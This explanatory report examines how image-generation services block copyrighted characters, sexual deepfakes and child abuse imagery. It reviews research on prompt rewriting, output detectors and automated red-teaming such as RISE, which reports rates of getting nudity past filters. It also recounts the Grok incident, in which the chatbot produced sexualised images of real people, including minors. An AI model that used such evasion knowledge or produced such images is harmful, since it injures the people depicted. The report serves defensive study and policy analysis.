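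OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused requests that named a character, but some descriptions got past its safeguards. Misspelled names are a much smaller problem for a filter that relies on a list of names, because the models usually failed to draw a character when its name contained even a minor spelling mistake.

A description can also produce a copyrighted character for someone who doesn't intend to copy one. Someone who asks for a generic hero for a school poster may get a protected one without recognising it, and He et al. warn that such users could still face legal liability.

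### Changing the request and steering the picture

Some services use prompt rewriting instead of refusing a risky request. A language model replaces the user's text with a longer description that is supposed to avoid protected features. He and colleagues imitated this by giving GPT-4 the rewriting instructions they had extracted from DALL·E.

A negative prompt tells the image model what to avoid. At each step of removing noise, a diffusion model makes one prediction from the wanted text and another from the unwanted text. Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, give the formula for combining them:

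combined prediction = ω × (prediction for the wanted text) + (1 − ω) × (prediction for the unwanted text)

At the common setting of ω = 7.5, the model multiplies the first prediction by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the second. This strengthens what only the wanted text calls for and suppresses what only the unwanted text calls for. Without a negative prompt, the second prediction comes from an empty text.

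The table shows how many of the 50 characters Playground drew under each combination, averaged over three runs.

| Content of the negative prompt | User's prompt is the name | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| The words "copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten associated keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting alone halved the number. But it turns a named request into a description, which can get past a list of names. The rewrites that failed contained more of the character's five strongest keywords than those that worked, with an average of 0.67 against 0.39.

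The full negative prompt alone removed about a third of the characters, and both methods together removed 86%. On other models, the combination cut the count from 33 to under 2 with Stable Diffusion XL and from 34 to 2 with DeepFloyd IF, but only from 28 to 11 with VideoFusion, the video model.

Telling the model to avoid any "copyrighted character" had no effect, probably because copyrighted characters look no different from other characters. The service therefore has to know which character to avoid. In their main tests, He and colleagues assumed that it does, although they also sketched two ways to identify the character from the prompt. Identifying it is easy when the user types the name and harder when the user only describes the character. A correct guess still helps in the harder case, since adding the right name to the negative prompt removed more than half of the characters that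 Playground drew from paragraph-length descriptions.

The researchers also checked whether the pictures still matched the request. They asked a model whether each picture showed the character's general traits, such as being a cartoon mouse, and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". The average rose from 0.75 to 0.81 when they combined the two methods. This suggests that the pictures would satisfy someone who wanted any cartoon mouse, but not someone who wanted Mickey Mouse.

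Sarna and colleagues, who work for the insurer Munich Re, repeated the test on the same 50 characters with human judges and added an instruction to invent something original and legally distinct. This instruction alone cut the rate of infringing pictures by 85% on Stable Diffusion 2, even though the prompt still contained the character's name, but by only 8% on the newer Stable Diffusion 3. Combining the instruction with rewriting and negative prompts brought the rate to zero on Stable Diffusion 2, but some characters still got through on Stable Diffusion 3 and on PixArt, another open model. The researchers suggest that larger models memorise more, which would make these methods weaker as models improve.

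The failures may also be concentrated in a few characters. In the sample pictures from PixArt, most characters changed beyond recognition when Sarna and colleagues added both the negative prompt and the instruction, but Groot, a walking tree from the Marvel films, stayed recognisable. A company that promised an owner it would suppress a particular character could not rely on an average across 50 characters.

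### Choosing the most ordinary picture

Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, present PREGen, a method that adds a step after images are generated. It builds on the legal principle that copyright protects more distinctive works more broadly. An image that looks like most others generated from the same prompt is therefore less likely to infringe.

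PREGen rewrites the prompt to remove references to a character, then produces 20 variations of the rewritten prompt. The image model makes one picture from each, using a negative prompt. PREGen converts each picture into a list of numbers that represents its content and calculates that list's average distance from the other 19. The user receives the picture with the smallest average distance. If one of the 20 shows a protected costume in full, it will probably be far from the rest, and PREGen will discard it.

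The researchers tested PREGen on three open models with the CopyCat characters. The "description" rows use descriptions of about 50 words that don't name the character.

| Model | User's prompt | No safeguard | Rewriting and negative prompt | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | Name | 39.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| PixArt-α | Name | 28.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Name | 41.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
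| Playground v2.5 | Description | 13.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| PixArt-α | Description | 13.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Description | 13.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

When prompts named the character, PREGen left at most half as many copyrighted characters in the output as the older method did. When prompts only described the character, PREGen left none, but rewriting and negative prompts had already removed more than nine-tenths of them. The difference is about one character in 50, and results varied by that much between runs.

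The selection step can also backfire when a phrase is so closely tied to one character that most of the 20 pictures show that character, because the most typical picture then shows it too. Chiba-Okabe and Su found such a phrase for Mario, and they vary the rewritten prompts partly to avoid this. Like He and colleagues' method, PREGen also needs the right character for the negative prompt. It discards 19 of every 20 pictures it makes, although 10 pictures per request were enough to match or beat the older method. Users lose some of the details they asked for, and the researchers warn that always choosing the most typical picture could reinforce stereotypes about people.

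### What commercial services let through in 2026

All these methods ran on open models in a laboratory. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested what people could get from 14 image systems in March 2026. Eleven were commercial services and three were open models that the team ran. The team works at Sony, which owns film and game characters. The team wrote 1,809 prompts about 201 subjects, including characters, celebrities and company logos. Some prompts named the subject, and others only described it.

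The open models refused no prompts. Among the commercial services, refusals ranged from about 1% of prompts for Stability AI's models to about 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2. Averaged over all 14 systems, about 50% of prompts that named the subject and 27 to 28% of prompts that didn't name it produced a picture with a recognisable subject.

The three strictest services were Titan, Amazon's Nova Canvas and Runway's Gen-4 Image. They refused about 80% of prompts that gave a name, including nearly all those naming a character or celebrity. Most of the named prompts they accepted asked for logos. They refused prompts without a name only a fifth to a half as often, so blocking by name works well against people who use the name but much less well against others.

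Some services evidently check more than names. Titan refused 29% of descriptions of about 30 words and 42% of those of about 60 words, perhaps because longer descriptions give a classifier more clues. Hoag and colleagues could not tell whether a service had blocked the prompt or the finished picture, because the error code was the same either way. They suspect that the strictest services filter both.

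A vision-language model, which can read pictures as well as text, judged whether each picture was recognisable, but it made many mistakes. On a separate set of 14,809 labelled pictures it was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 53.5% for always answering "no". The published scores imply that it found about 86% of the pictures that showed the intended subject but also flagged nearly half of those that did not, though some of these may have shown a different character or logo. The true rates of recognisable pictures could therefore be well below 50% and 27%. The refusal rates do not depend on this model.

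### Recognising a character in a finished picture

Careful wording doesn't help a user get past an output detector, but the detector has to recognise a character in a new pose, costume or drawing style. Methods designed to find exact copies fail at this. In one test on cartoon characters, *CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that four established measures of image similarity were right between 50% and 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

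Vision-language models are better at this because they have learned what the characters look like, but their answers depend on how the developer words the question. *COPYLENS* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for a good wording. One model examines pictures and reports any copyrighted character. A second model measures how well those reports agree with human judgements and rewrites the instructions, and the cycle repeats. The team collected these judgements on more than 7,000 AI-generated pictures of over 100 popular characters. This approach improved detection by 5 to 10% over recent methods.

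The team tested CopyLens on a detector, the open model Qwen2-VL-7B. CopyLens doesn't change what the image model can draw, so a company would have to connect such a detector to its service and withhold the pictures it flags. With the best instructions, the detector's agreement with human judgments reached about 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people and the detector each judged half the pictures to be infringing, they would agree on about 83% of them.

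This is good enough to catch many pictures of famous characters, but a service that makes millions of pictures a day would still have many errors. Obscure characters are likely to be harder to catch because the detector can identify only those it has learned, so an independent artist whose character has a few thousand fans would probably get less protection than Disney.

### From a recognisable character to an unlawful picture

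Even a perfect detector could determine only whether a picture shows a certain character, not whether the picture is unlawful. According to *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), an owner who alleges copying has to prove that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the original and that the new work is substantially similar to it. The opportunity is usually easy to prove for a famous character, whose picture is all over the internet, but the tests for substantial similarity are vague and differ between jurisdictions. Copyright also protects only the particular expression of an idea, so anybody may draw a cartoon mouse.

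A substantially similar picture may still be lawful, since the artist may have a licence or a court may accept the picture as parody. gen-ai.news' *Disney bets on Adobe's Firefly to create brand-safe AI models* (2026) describes a partnership with Adobe that will give Disney's creative teams custom image models. Those teams may well need pictures of Disney characters, which a general detector would block. A service can handle licences by recording which accounts may use which characters. Parody is harder because it depends on what the picture comments on and how much it borrows, and a detector that only identifies characters can't determine either.

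CopyJudge tries to automate the legal comparison. It follows a test American courts use, which separates a work's ideas from its expression, sets aside the parts that nobody can own, and compares what is left. One model describes the elements of the original and of the generated picture, and another filters out the generic ones. Three copies of GPT-4o then score the similarity from 0 to 1 and revise their scores for up to five rounds, using each other's reasons. A final model produces the verdict, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as infringement.

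Liu and colleagues report 91.67% accuracy on cartoon characters, or 55 correct answers out of 60. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate between about 82% and 96%. The team picked the pictures by hand, choosing one infringing and one harmless example for each of ten characters from each of three image models. This selection probably left out the borderline cases that lead to lawsuits. For each method, the team used the threshold that gave the best results.

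On a larger and less selective set of 4,000 picture pairs, CopyJudge was right 75.67% of the time. That is only slightly better than calling every pair harmless, which would be right about 73% of the time, although CopyJudge did find infringing pairs. The simplest methods in the comparison scored about 27%, the same as calling every pair infringing. A rival method trained on 36,000 similar pairs reached 79.9%, but it did badly on the cartoons.

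Neither set contains a court's decision. In the larger one, people rated similarity from 0 to 5, and the researchers treated ratings of 4 and above as infringement. The results show that CopyJudge can often match human impressions of similarity, especially in clear cases, but not that it can predict a ruling. It was not designed to account for licences or whether the maker had access to the original.

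Research on written works has found the same limit. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested automated scoring of similarity between texts under European Union law. The scores were more reliable for very high or very low similarity than for borderline cases, and they varied most on characters and on pastiche, the imitation of a style. The researchers caution that their test cases, which they wrote themselves, cannot show whether the scores would agree with lawyers or courts.

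A company can still use such scores to decide which pictures a person should check. Startups already sell this kind of service. CopySight, for example, offers studios and artists a tool for checking whether their AI-generated work breaches copyright (Cheng, 2026, *Can a Copyright Risk Detector for AI-Created Media Protect Artists and Studios?*). A studio with a few hundred pictures for a film has time for that review, but a public service has to decide within seconds.

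### Leaving characters out of the training data

A model that had never seen a character would be unlikely to draw it by accident. Adobe trained its image model, Firefly, on licensed and public-domain content, which gives it a stronger legal position than a model trained on the open web. But gen-ai.news gives no figures on how often Firefly draws other companies' characters. The studies by He and colleagues, Chiba-Okabe and Su, and Sarna and colleagues all used models that were already trained. None of these sources compares a model trained with a character to one trained without it, so they can't show how much it would help to exclude characters from the training data.

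The closest evidence comes from Creţu and colleagues, who tested a Pokémon character too new to be in the model's training data. The model never drew the character until they fine-tuned the model on pictures of it. Excluding every picture of a character from the training data may therefore stop accidental copies, at least of characters with unusual designs.

A developer who wanted to exclude an existing character from the training data would struggle to find every picture of it. Official film stills are easy to find, but fans also draw the character in their own styles, and it appears on lunch boxes, birthday cakes and children's T-shirts in family photographs. The captions on those photographs may mention only the birthday or the child. The best caption search missed about two-fifths of the pictures of children that Creţu's team looked for. A search for a character's name could do worse,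 because people have even less reason to mention a figure in the background.

Searching the pictures themselves would find more, but it requires running a detector on billions of images, and the detector would make the errors described above. Licensing doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a photographer can license a picture of a toy shop to an image library without owning the rights to any of the characters on the shelves.

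The exclusion list would also keep changing, because companies create new characters every year and the copyrights on old ones expire. In the United States, the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse entered the public domain in 2024, while later versions remained protected. Each change would require retraining the model.

### Sora 2 and Midjourney

Copyright owners and AI developers have disagreed sharply in two disputes over where to enforce the ban. OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model with its own app, on September 30, 2025. Users soon made many videos with close likenesses of Japanese animated characters. OpenAI responded with an opt-out system, which required owners to apply if they objected.

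On October 27, 2025, CODA, a Japanese trade body whose members include publishers and animation studios, asked OpenAI not to train on its members' works without permission. It argued that Japanese copyright law generally requires prior permission. *OpenAIがSora 2を権利者のオプトアウト方式で公開し*, a Japanese compilation of news reports from 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, describes the exchange and lists it as unresolved.

CODA asked for control over the training data, while OpenAI offered a way to object afterwards. A company can meet an individual objection by blocking a character at the prompt or the output, without changing the model. To apply CODA's rule to a finished model, OpenAI would have had to get permission from the copyright owners or retrain the model without their works.

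Sora has been unavailable since April 26, 2026, according to a notice later added to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The two sides had not settled the question by then. A deal between Disney and OpenAI over Sora also collapsed. Disney has since arranged for TikTok users' fan-made short videos of its characters to appear on its streaming service, according to Lang's *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+* (2026).

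The other dispute is still in court. Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed a few months later. Сизов (2026), in *Midjourney*, reports that Disney and Universal complained that Midjourney's models could produce characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader. Midjourney argues that training on copyrighted pictures is fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, has said they don't want to shut Midjourney down, only to make it stop copying their films and programmes.

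That demand could apply both to the copies Midjourney makes for training and to the pictures its users receive. An output detector would deal only with the pictures. If the court accepts the fair-use argument, the studios could still object to the pictures, and the dispute would depend on how well filters work. If the court rejects it, even a perfect filter would not make the training lawful.

In June 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. In August, the studios opposed Midjourney's attempt to narrow the case. Midjourney relied on a March Supreme Court ruling that limits when internet providers are liable for their customers' infringement. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against a company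 that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

On September 29, 2026, the court approved a procedure that both sides had agreed on for examining Midjourney's training data. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026), the company must copy all the images and videos used for versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. The two sides were therefore still gathering evidence that autumn, and the order did not require Midjourney to add any safeguard. The data could show how many training pictures contain the studios' characters and, if the captions are included, how many of those pictures have the characters' names in their captions.

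## What stops sexual images of real people?

A detector can learn to recognise a famous character from the thousands of pictures of it online, but not every private person who has ever posted a photograph. Keeping a person out of the training data doesn't help either, because the model can copy the face from a photograph the user uploads.

A model that receives a beach photograph can't determine whether the user is the person in it, an ex-partner or a stranger, let alone whether the person consented. Safeguards therefore check for what a program can detect, such as a name, a face or bare skin.

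In Canada, the company must obtain consent from the person shown. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports an investigation into the chatbot Grok, treats a sexual deepfake (a realistic picture made or altered by AI) as personal information about the person it appears to show, even though the model invented the body. The consent must be express because the information is sensitive and can cause serious harm. The commissioner added that people who share a holiday photograph with friends don't expect a stranger to make a sexual picture from it.

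### What a service can check

Blocking names is the easiest check to run, and it works well against people who type a celebrity's name. But a user who uploads a photograph doesn't have to type a name, and a service can't block the names of private people without affecting everyone who shares those names.

Face recognition can help prevent some sexual images of real people. A service could compare an uploaded face with those of celebrities, or of people who have asked for protection. To protect everyone, it would need a database of everyone's faces, which would be a serious privacy risk. A correct match would also only identify the person, not show whether they had agreed to the image.

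A service can refuse all sexual edits of uploaded photographs without identifying the people in them. This also stops adults from making sexual images of themselves, but most companies can probably accept that. The hard part is recognising which edits are sexual. Refusing every edit of a person would avoid this problem, but it would also block harmless edits, such as trying out a haircut or removing a stranger from a wedding photograph.

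A nudity detector checks the finished picture. The developer has to decide how much bare skin to allow, and the detector may also need to check the uploaded photograph, as OpenAI's monitor does, to determine whether the person is real.

Verifying consent is the only one of these checks that addresses whether the person in the photograph agreed. A service could, for example, ask that person to confirm on live video. This would slow editing and require the company to handle sensitive data, and somebody could still pressure the person into agreeing. X and xAI, the companies behind Grok, told the Canadian commissioner that they had no process for obtaining consent.

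OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares checks on the prompt with checks on the picture. The company wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures of all kinds, including sexual ones. An automated grader identified the pictures that broke the rules, and OpenAI calculated how many of them each check would have caught. In "thinking" mode, the system reasons about the request before it draws.

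| Mode | Pictures that broke the rules | Caught by the prompt check | Caught by the image check | Caught by at least one | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 685 of 3,112 (22.0%) | 77.2% | 87.3% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Thinking | 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) | 47.8% | 76.9% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The image check caught more than the prompt check in both modes, but the prompt check still added 9 to 11 percentage points to the share caught. The two checks failed almost independently. In standard mode, 3.9% got past both, compared with the 2.9% expected if their failures were independent. Xin and colleagues got a worse result when they used one filter for both checks on a language model.

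Thinking mode made far fewer forbidden pictures than standard mode because OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into harmless ones. The forbidden pictures it did make were harder to catch, so the share of all pictures that broke the rules and escaped both checks was nearly the same, at about 0.9% in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. These figures don't separate pictures of real people from other violations, so the rate for sexual deepfakes could be higher or lower.

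None of these checks restrains people who run a downloadable deepfake model on their own computer.

### How Grok came to undress people

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began using the chatbot Grok to make sexual pictures of real people in very large numbers. X Corp. runs the network, and its sister company xAI develops Grok. People could reach Grok through a feature inside X, through a separate app and website, or by tagging the @Grok account in a public conversation. The account replied in the same conversation, so the resulting pictures were public by default.

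The commissioner's timeline shows that xAI added the necessary abilities over several months. In March 2025, the @Grok account began making pictures from text, and about a month later it could also edit existing ones. In July, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at preserving the face in the original photograph. On December 23 and 24, the company added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those that other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and download it or post it on X.

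With the new button, a user didn't need to find and upload a photograph, because the victim or somebody who knew them had already posted it on X.

X and xAI told the commissioner that they had safeguards at the time, but that "adversarial users" got around them with innocent-sounding requests. That may explain how the requests got past a prompt classifier, but not why no output detector stopped the pictures. Either the companies had no effective check on finished pictures, or their rules allowed pictures of people in very little clothing.

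xAI said it started investigating on December 28. On the same day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls, aged roughly 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing.

The commissioner cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, that Grok made about 3 million sexualised pictures between December 29 and January 8, or about 11,000 an hour. The estimate includes more than 23,000 pictures of children. News reports put the total at 1.8 million, or roughly 7,000 an hour. The commissioner took no position on the number but concluded that the companies' services contained sexual images of children and non-consensual images of adults. The companies did not deny this.

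Another nonprofit, AI Forensics, examined more than 20,000 pictures that Grok made between December 25 and January 1. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of them, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. About 2% of the pictures showed people who looked 18 or younger.

### The restrictions of January 2026

X first limited image editing to paying users, starting on January 9, according to *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images* (Mullick, 2026). This reduced the number of people who could make the pictures and probably made them easier to trace, but it didn't change what a paying user could make.

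The next restrictions dealt with content. On January 15, the British online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), reported that X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) describes a narrower promise, that Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal. Under that restriction, a user in a country without such a law could still make a picture of somebody in a country that has one. Mullick also reports later limits on edits that show real people in revealing contexts, and a promise to look for violations proactively.

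By January 13 and 14, AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in close to 10% of the pictures it sampled, down from 53% two weeks earlier. The drop suggests that the restrictions had some effect, but it doesn't show which one mattered. X had introduced the paid limit by then and may have started on the others, and public anger could also have put some users off. The percentage also doesn't show how many such pictures Grok made. If it was still making a million pictures a week, 10% would be 100,000.

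"Minimal attire" is also a rough measure. It includes swimsuit pictures that people requested of themselves or of invented characters, and it misses sexual pictures of fully dressed people.

### What investigators found in June

The Canadian commissioner published his findings on June 11, 2026. He accepted that X and xAI now had several layers of safeguards but found that the companies had not shown how well the safeguards worked. He therefore upheld the complaint and recorded it as unresolved. The companies agreed to report regularly to his office on the safeguards' effectiveness. In a separate statement, he said that the protections should have been in place from the start (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026).

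X and xAI disputed the findings. They said they were taking all reasonable steps and that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate, since a user chooses the picture and writes the request. They also argued that people used the tools for personal and artistic purposes, which would exempt the companies from obtaining consent. The commissioner answered that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. The commissioner's argument seems stronger, because a victim usually has no relationship with the user, and only the company can check every request.

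xAI had also been late in assessing the risks. It didn't finish its privacy impact assessment of Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after launch, according to Mondaq.

No one can use the companies' own figures to calculate how often the safeguards fail. X said that by March 6 it had removed 126 posts containing child abuse imagery or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. That number depends on users noticing and reporting the posts. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a similar figure for its own app and website, where pictures stay private unless the user shares a link.

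IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that the magazine WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of well-known women still on Grok in June. xAI removed the links WIRED had found. A picture can stay online long after someone made it, so this is better evidence about xAI's moderation than about what Grok would still generate. But because the women were famous, they should have been the easiest victims to protect with a list of names or faces.

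Other regulators have not yet reached a conclusion. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the British case was still open on October 14 and had been narrowed to the company's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission is also investigating. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle argues that the EU's existing rules on the risks of large platforms should already have helped prevent the scandal, and sees the Grok investigation as a test of whether the EU can enforce them.

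### How often testers still get nudity from stricter services

Grok's safeguards were unusually weak, so we can't infer much from its case about how well stricter services block such images. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) tested several stricter services in September 2026 with an automated attacker that searches for ways past their filters. The main test used text prompts to try to produce female nudity in general and did not try to make pictures of real victims.

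The researchers requested three pictures for every prompt and counted the prompt as a success if human reviewers judged at least one picture explicit. Borderline pictures didn't count. The attacker first spent 2,500 requests on each service looking for approaches that worked, then used the best five for another 1,500 requests.

| Service | Successful prompts during the search | Successful prompts with the best approaches | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
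|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 5.16% | 13.33% | 21 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 5.72% | 9.47% | 31 |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 1.52% | 3.27% | 91 |

The last column applies the formula for Qα to the success rates in the column before it. On GPT-Image-2, 91 prompts amount to 273 pictures, far fewer than the 2,500 requests the search took. The search therefore accounts for most of the requests, and anyone who obtained a working approach could skip it. An ordinary user would also have to make all these requests without losing their account.

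GPT-Image-2, the newer OpenAI model, resisted attacks about four times as well as DALL·E 3, which dates from 2023. Its figure applies to the default moderation setting, and developers who build on the model can choose a much more permissive one. A fourth service, Leonardo.ai, was far easier to attack, with 40.1% of prompts succeeding during the search alone.

These rates are lower than in earlier research, largely because Kharlapenko and colleagues judged success more strictly. For example, an automated attack called RPG-RT was originally reported to succeed 31% of the time on DALL·E 3. When Kharlapenko's team ran it, 17 of 33 prompts succeeded according to a widely used nudity detector, but only 3 of 990 pictures counted as successes according to a more accurate automated judge, which the team had checked against human labels. Three other published attacks produced no picture on DALL·E 3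 that human reviewers confirmed as explicit.

Some of the earlier methods may have done badly for other reasons. The team couldn't always obtain the original prompts or training data, and OpenAI may have fixed the weaknesses that the first experiments exploited. The human labels are also imperfect, because the reviewers belonged to the research team and their agreement on nudity was moderate, at 0.46 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

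### What nudity detectors miss

NudeNet, the detector that accepted so many of RPG-RT's pictures, is an open-source program that looks for exposed body parts. Researchers have often used it to judge attacks, and a service could also use it as an output detector. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared its classifications with human labels on pictures from several services. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that can interpret pictures, after giving it detailed written criteria.

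| Service that made the pictures | Explicit pictures NudeNet found | NudeNet's flags that were correct | Explicit pictures Gemini found | Gemini's flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 5% | 17% | 91% | 56% |
| DALL·E 3 | 8% | 67% | 70% | 67% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 12% | 60% | 73% | 51% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 24% | 71% | 71% | 68% |

In their summary, the researchers say NudeNet found only 4–8% of confirmed violations on the hardest targets, although it found 24% on GPT-Image-2. Gemini found most of the violations on every target, but a third to a half of its flags were wrong.

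NudeNet would probably do better on ordinary nude photographs. The pictures in this test had already got past each service's own safeguards, which had presumably removed the obvious cases. The result is still relevant to a developer who wants to add NudeNet to existing safeguards, because it would have to catch the pictures they miss.

NudeNet also flagged many harmless pictures from RPG-RT as nudity, which low detection rates don't explain. In that experiment, the attacking program received a reward whenever NudeNet reported nudity, so it learned to produce pictures that triggered NudeNet without being explicit. A detector can therefore miss most real violations and still exaggerate an attack's success.

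A stricter threshold helped much more in another experiment. Kharlapenko and colleagues put OpenAI's moderation classifiers around FLUX.2, an open image model. The output classifier scores each picture from 0 to 1, and the system withholds pictures that score above a chosen threshold. The researchers trained three versions of two earlier attackers against a lenient threshold of 0.85, and between 2.9% and 13.0% of the resulting pictures succeeded. When they lowered the threshold to 0.05, the success rate fell to zero for all three versions.

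Training the attackers directly against the strict threshold didn't help, because they learn from their successes and had almost none. RISE is built to cope better with rare successes. In small runs against the same strict system, about 3% of its prompts still worked, according to the automated judge.

The comparison doesn't show how many harmless pictures the strict threshold would block. The number could be large, since the system would withhold even a picture that the classifier scored at only 0.06. A service for children's schoolbooks could accept those errors more easily than one for fashion designers or medical illustrators.

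Even an accurate nudity detector would miss many sexual pictures of real people. Many of Grok's pictures showed people in underwear or swimwear, which the RISE reviewers would probably not have counted as explicit. The same picture might be an ordinary advertisement if a professional model had posed for it. A check could detect that clothing had been removed by comparing the result with the uploaded photograph, but not by examining the result alone.

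### Known abuse images and new ones

Child abuse imagery is different because consent is irrelevant, so a detector can look for the forbidden content itself. One method companies use is hash matching, which converts a picture into a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of images that people have verified as abuse. With perceptual hashing, the fingerprint changes little when somebody resizes or slightly alters the picture. A match is strong evidence because a person has already judged the original.

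Hash matching recognises only pictures whose fingerprints are already on a list. It can stop a user from uploading a known abuse image to edit it, but it can't stop an image model from generating abuse imagery, because the model makes a new picture every time. It also doesn't recognise an innocent school photograph that somebody uploads to turn into abuse imagery. Once investigators add a generated picture to a list, matching can help stop it from spreading. According to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of such material, offers a list of AI-generated abuse images.

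Classifiers fill this gap by estimating how likely an unfamiliar picture is to show abuse. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes a system that checked uploads for known images with hash matching and for possible new ones with a classifier from Thorn. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released its own classifier, which vetted organisations can use for free. NCMEC helped the company train and test it on material from past cases, which most developers could not legally possess. The classifier also gives a separate signal when a picture may be AI-generated, which helps investigators determine whether there is a real child to find.

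In a test on user-uploaded pictures, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200, raising the share of correct flags from 20% to 38%. Reviewers would have about half as many pictures to look at, which matters because the work can harm their mental health.

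Outside companies tested the classifier. Reviewers at fal confirmed that 72% of its high-confidence flags were new abuse imagery. SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These results are encouraging, but fal's figure doesn't show how many abusive pictures the classifier missed, and SafetyKit's covers only drawings and animations.

The misses also vary by race. In OpenAI's tests, the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). It therefore missed images tagged as showing Black people at about 2.5 to 4 times the rate for other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the difference. Other developers of such classifiers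 don't publish comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether their products are any better.

Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* adds that vendors often don't disclose even which detection method their classifiers use. Some classifiers rely on indirect signals, such as a person's estimated age, and miss abuse imagery that doesn't fit those signals. A company that doesn't know its classifier works this way may set the wrong threshold or send the wrong cases to its reviewers.

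A classifier's result is only an estimate, so people still have to check it. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI gives access only to organisations that can review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC. ROOST makes free safety software for both tasks.

OpenAI also introduced a penalty for attempts to find abuse material with ChatGPT. When the service detects an attempt, it interrupts the user with a warning, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Without the pause, the user could try again within seconds. Repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities.

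For adults, hash matching can help once a victim has reported a deepfake, because the service can add the image's fingerprint to a list and block further copies. But the victim has to discover the deepfake first, and a user who still has the original photograph can make another deepfake with a different fingerprint.

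## How long do combined safeguards hold out against expert testers?

The best-defended hosted models now hold out against expert testers for hours, while some earlier ones failed within minutes. Their developers rely on defence in depth, combining safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that developers were adopting this approach, and that protection is stronger when the safeguards span training, deployment and later monitoring. An extra safeguard adds less protection if it fails on the same attacks as the others.

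### When two filters miss the same attacks

Suppose a prompt classifier and an output detector each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get past both. Between these extremes, the share that gets through is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%. For a 95% chance of success, an attacker would need 299 attempts at 1%, 80 at 3.7% and 29 at 10%.

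Filters trained on similar data tend to fail together. Developers often build two filters from the same list of forbidden content, the same machine-written examples and the same kind of language model. If the examples leave out a topic or a language, neither filter learns to recognise it. The single filter that Xin and colleagues used for both checks had this weakness. OpenAI's two image checks were much closer to independent, probably because one checks text and the other checks an image.

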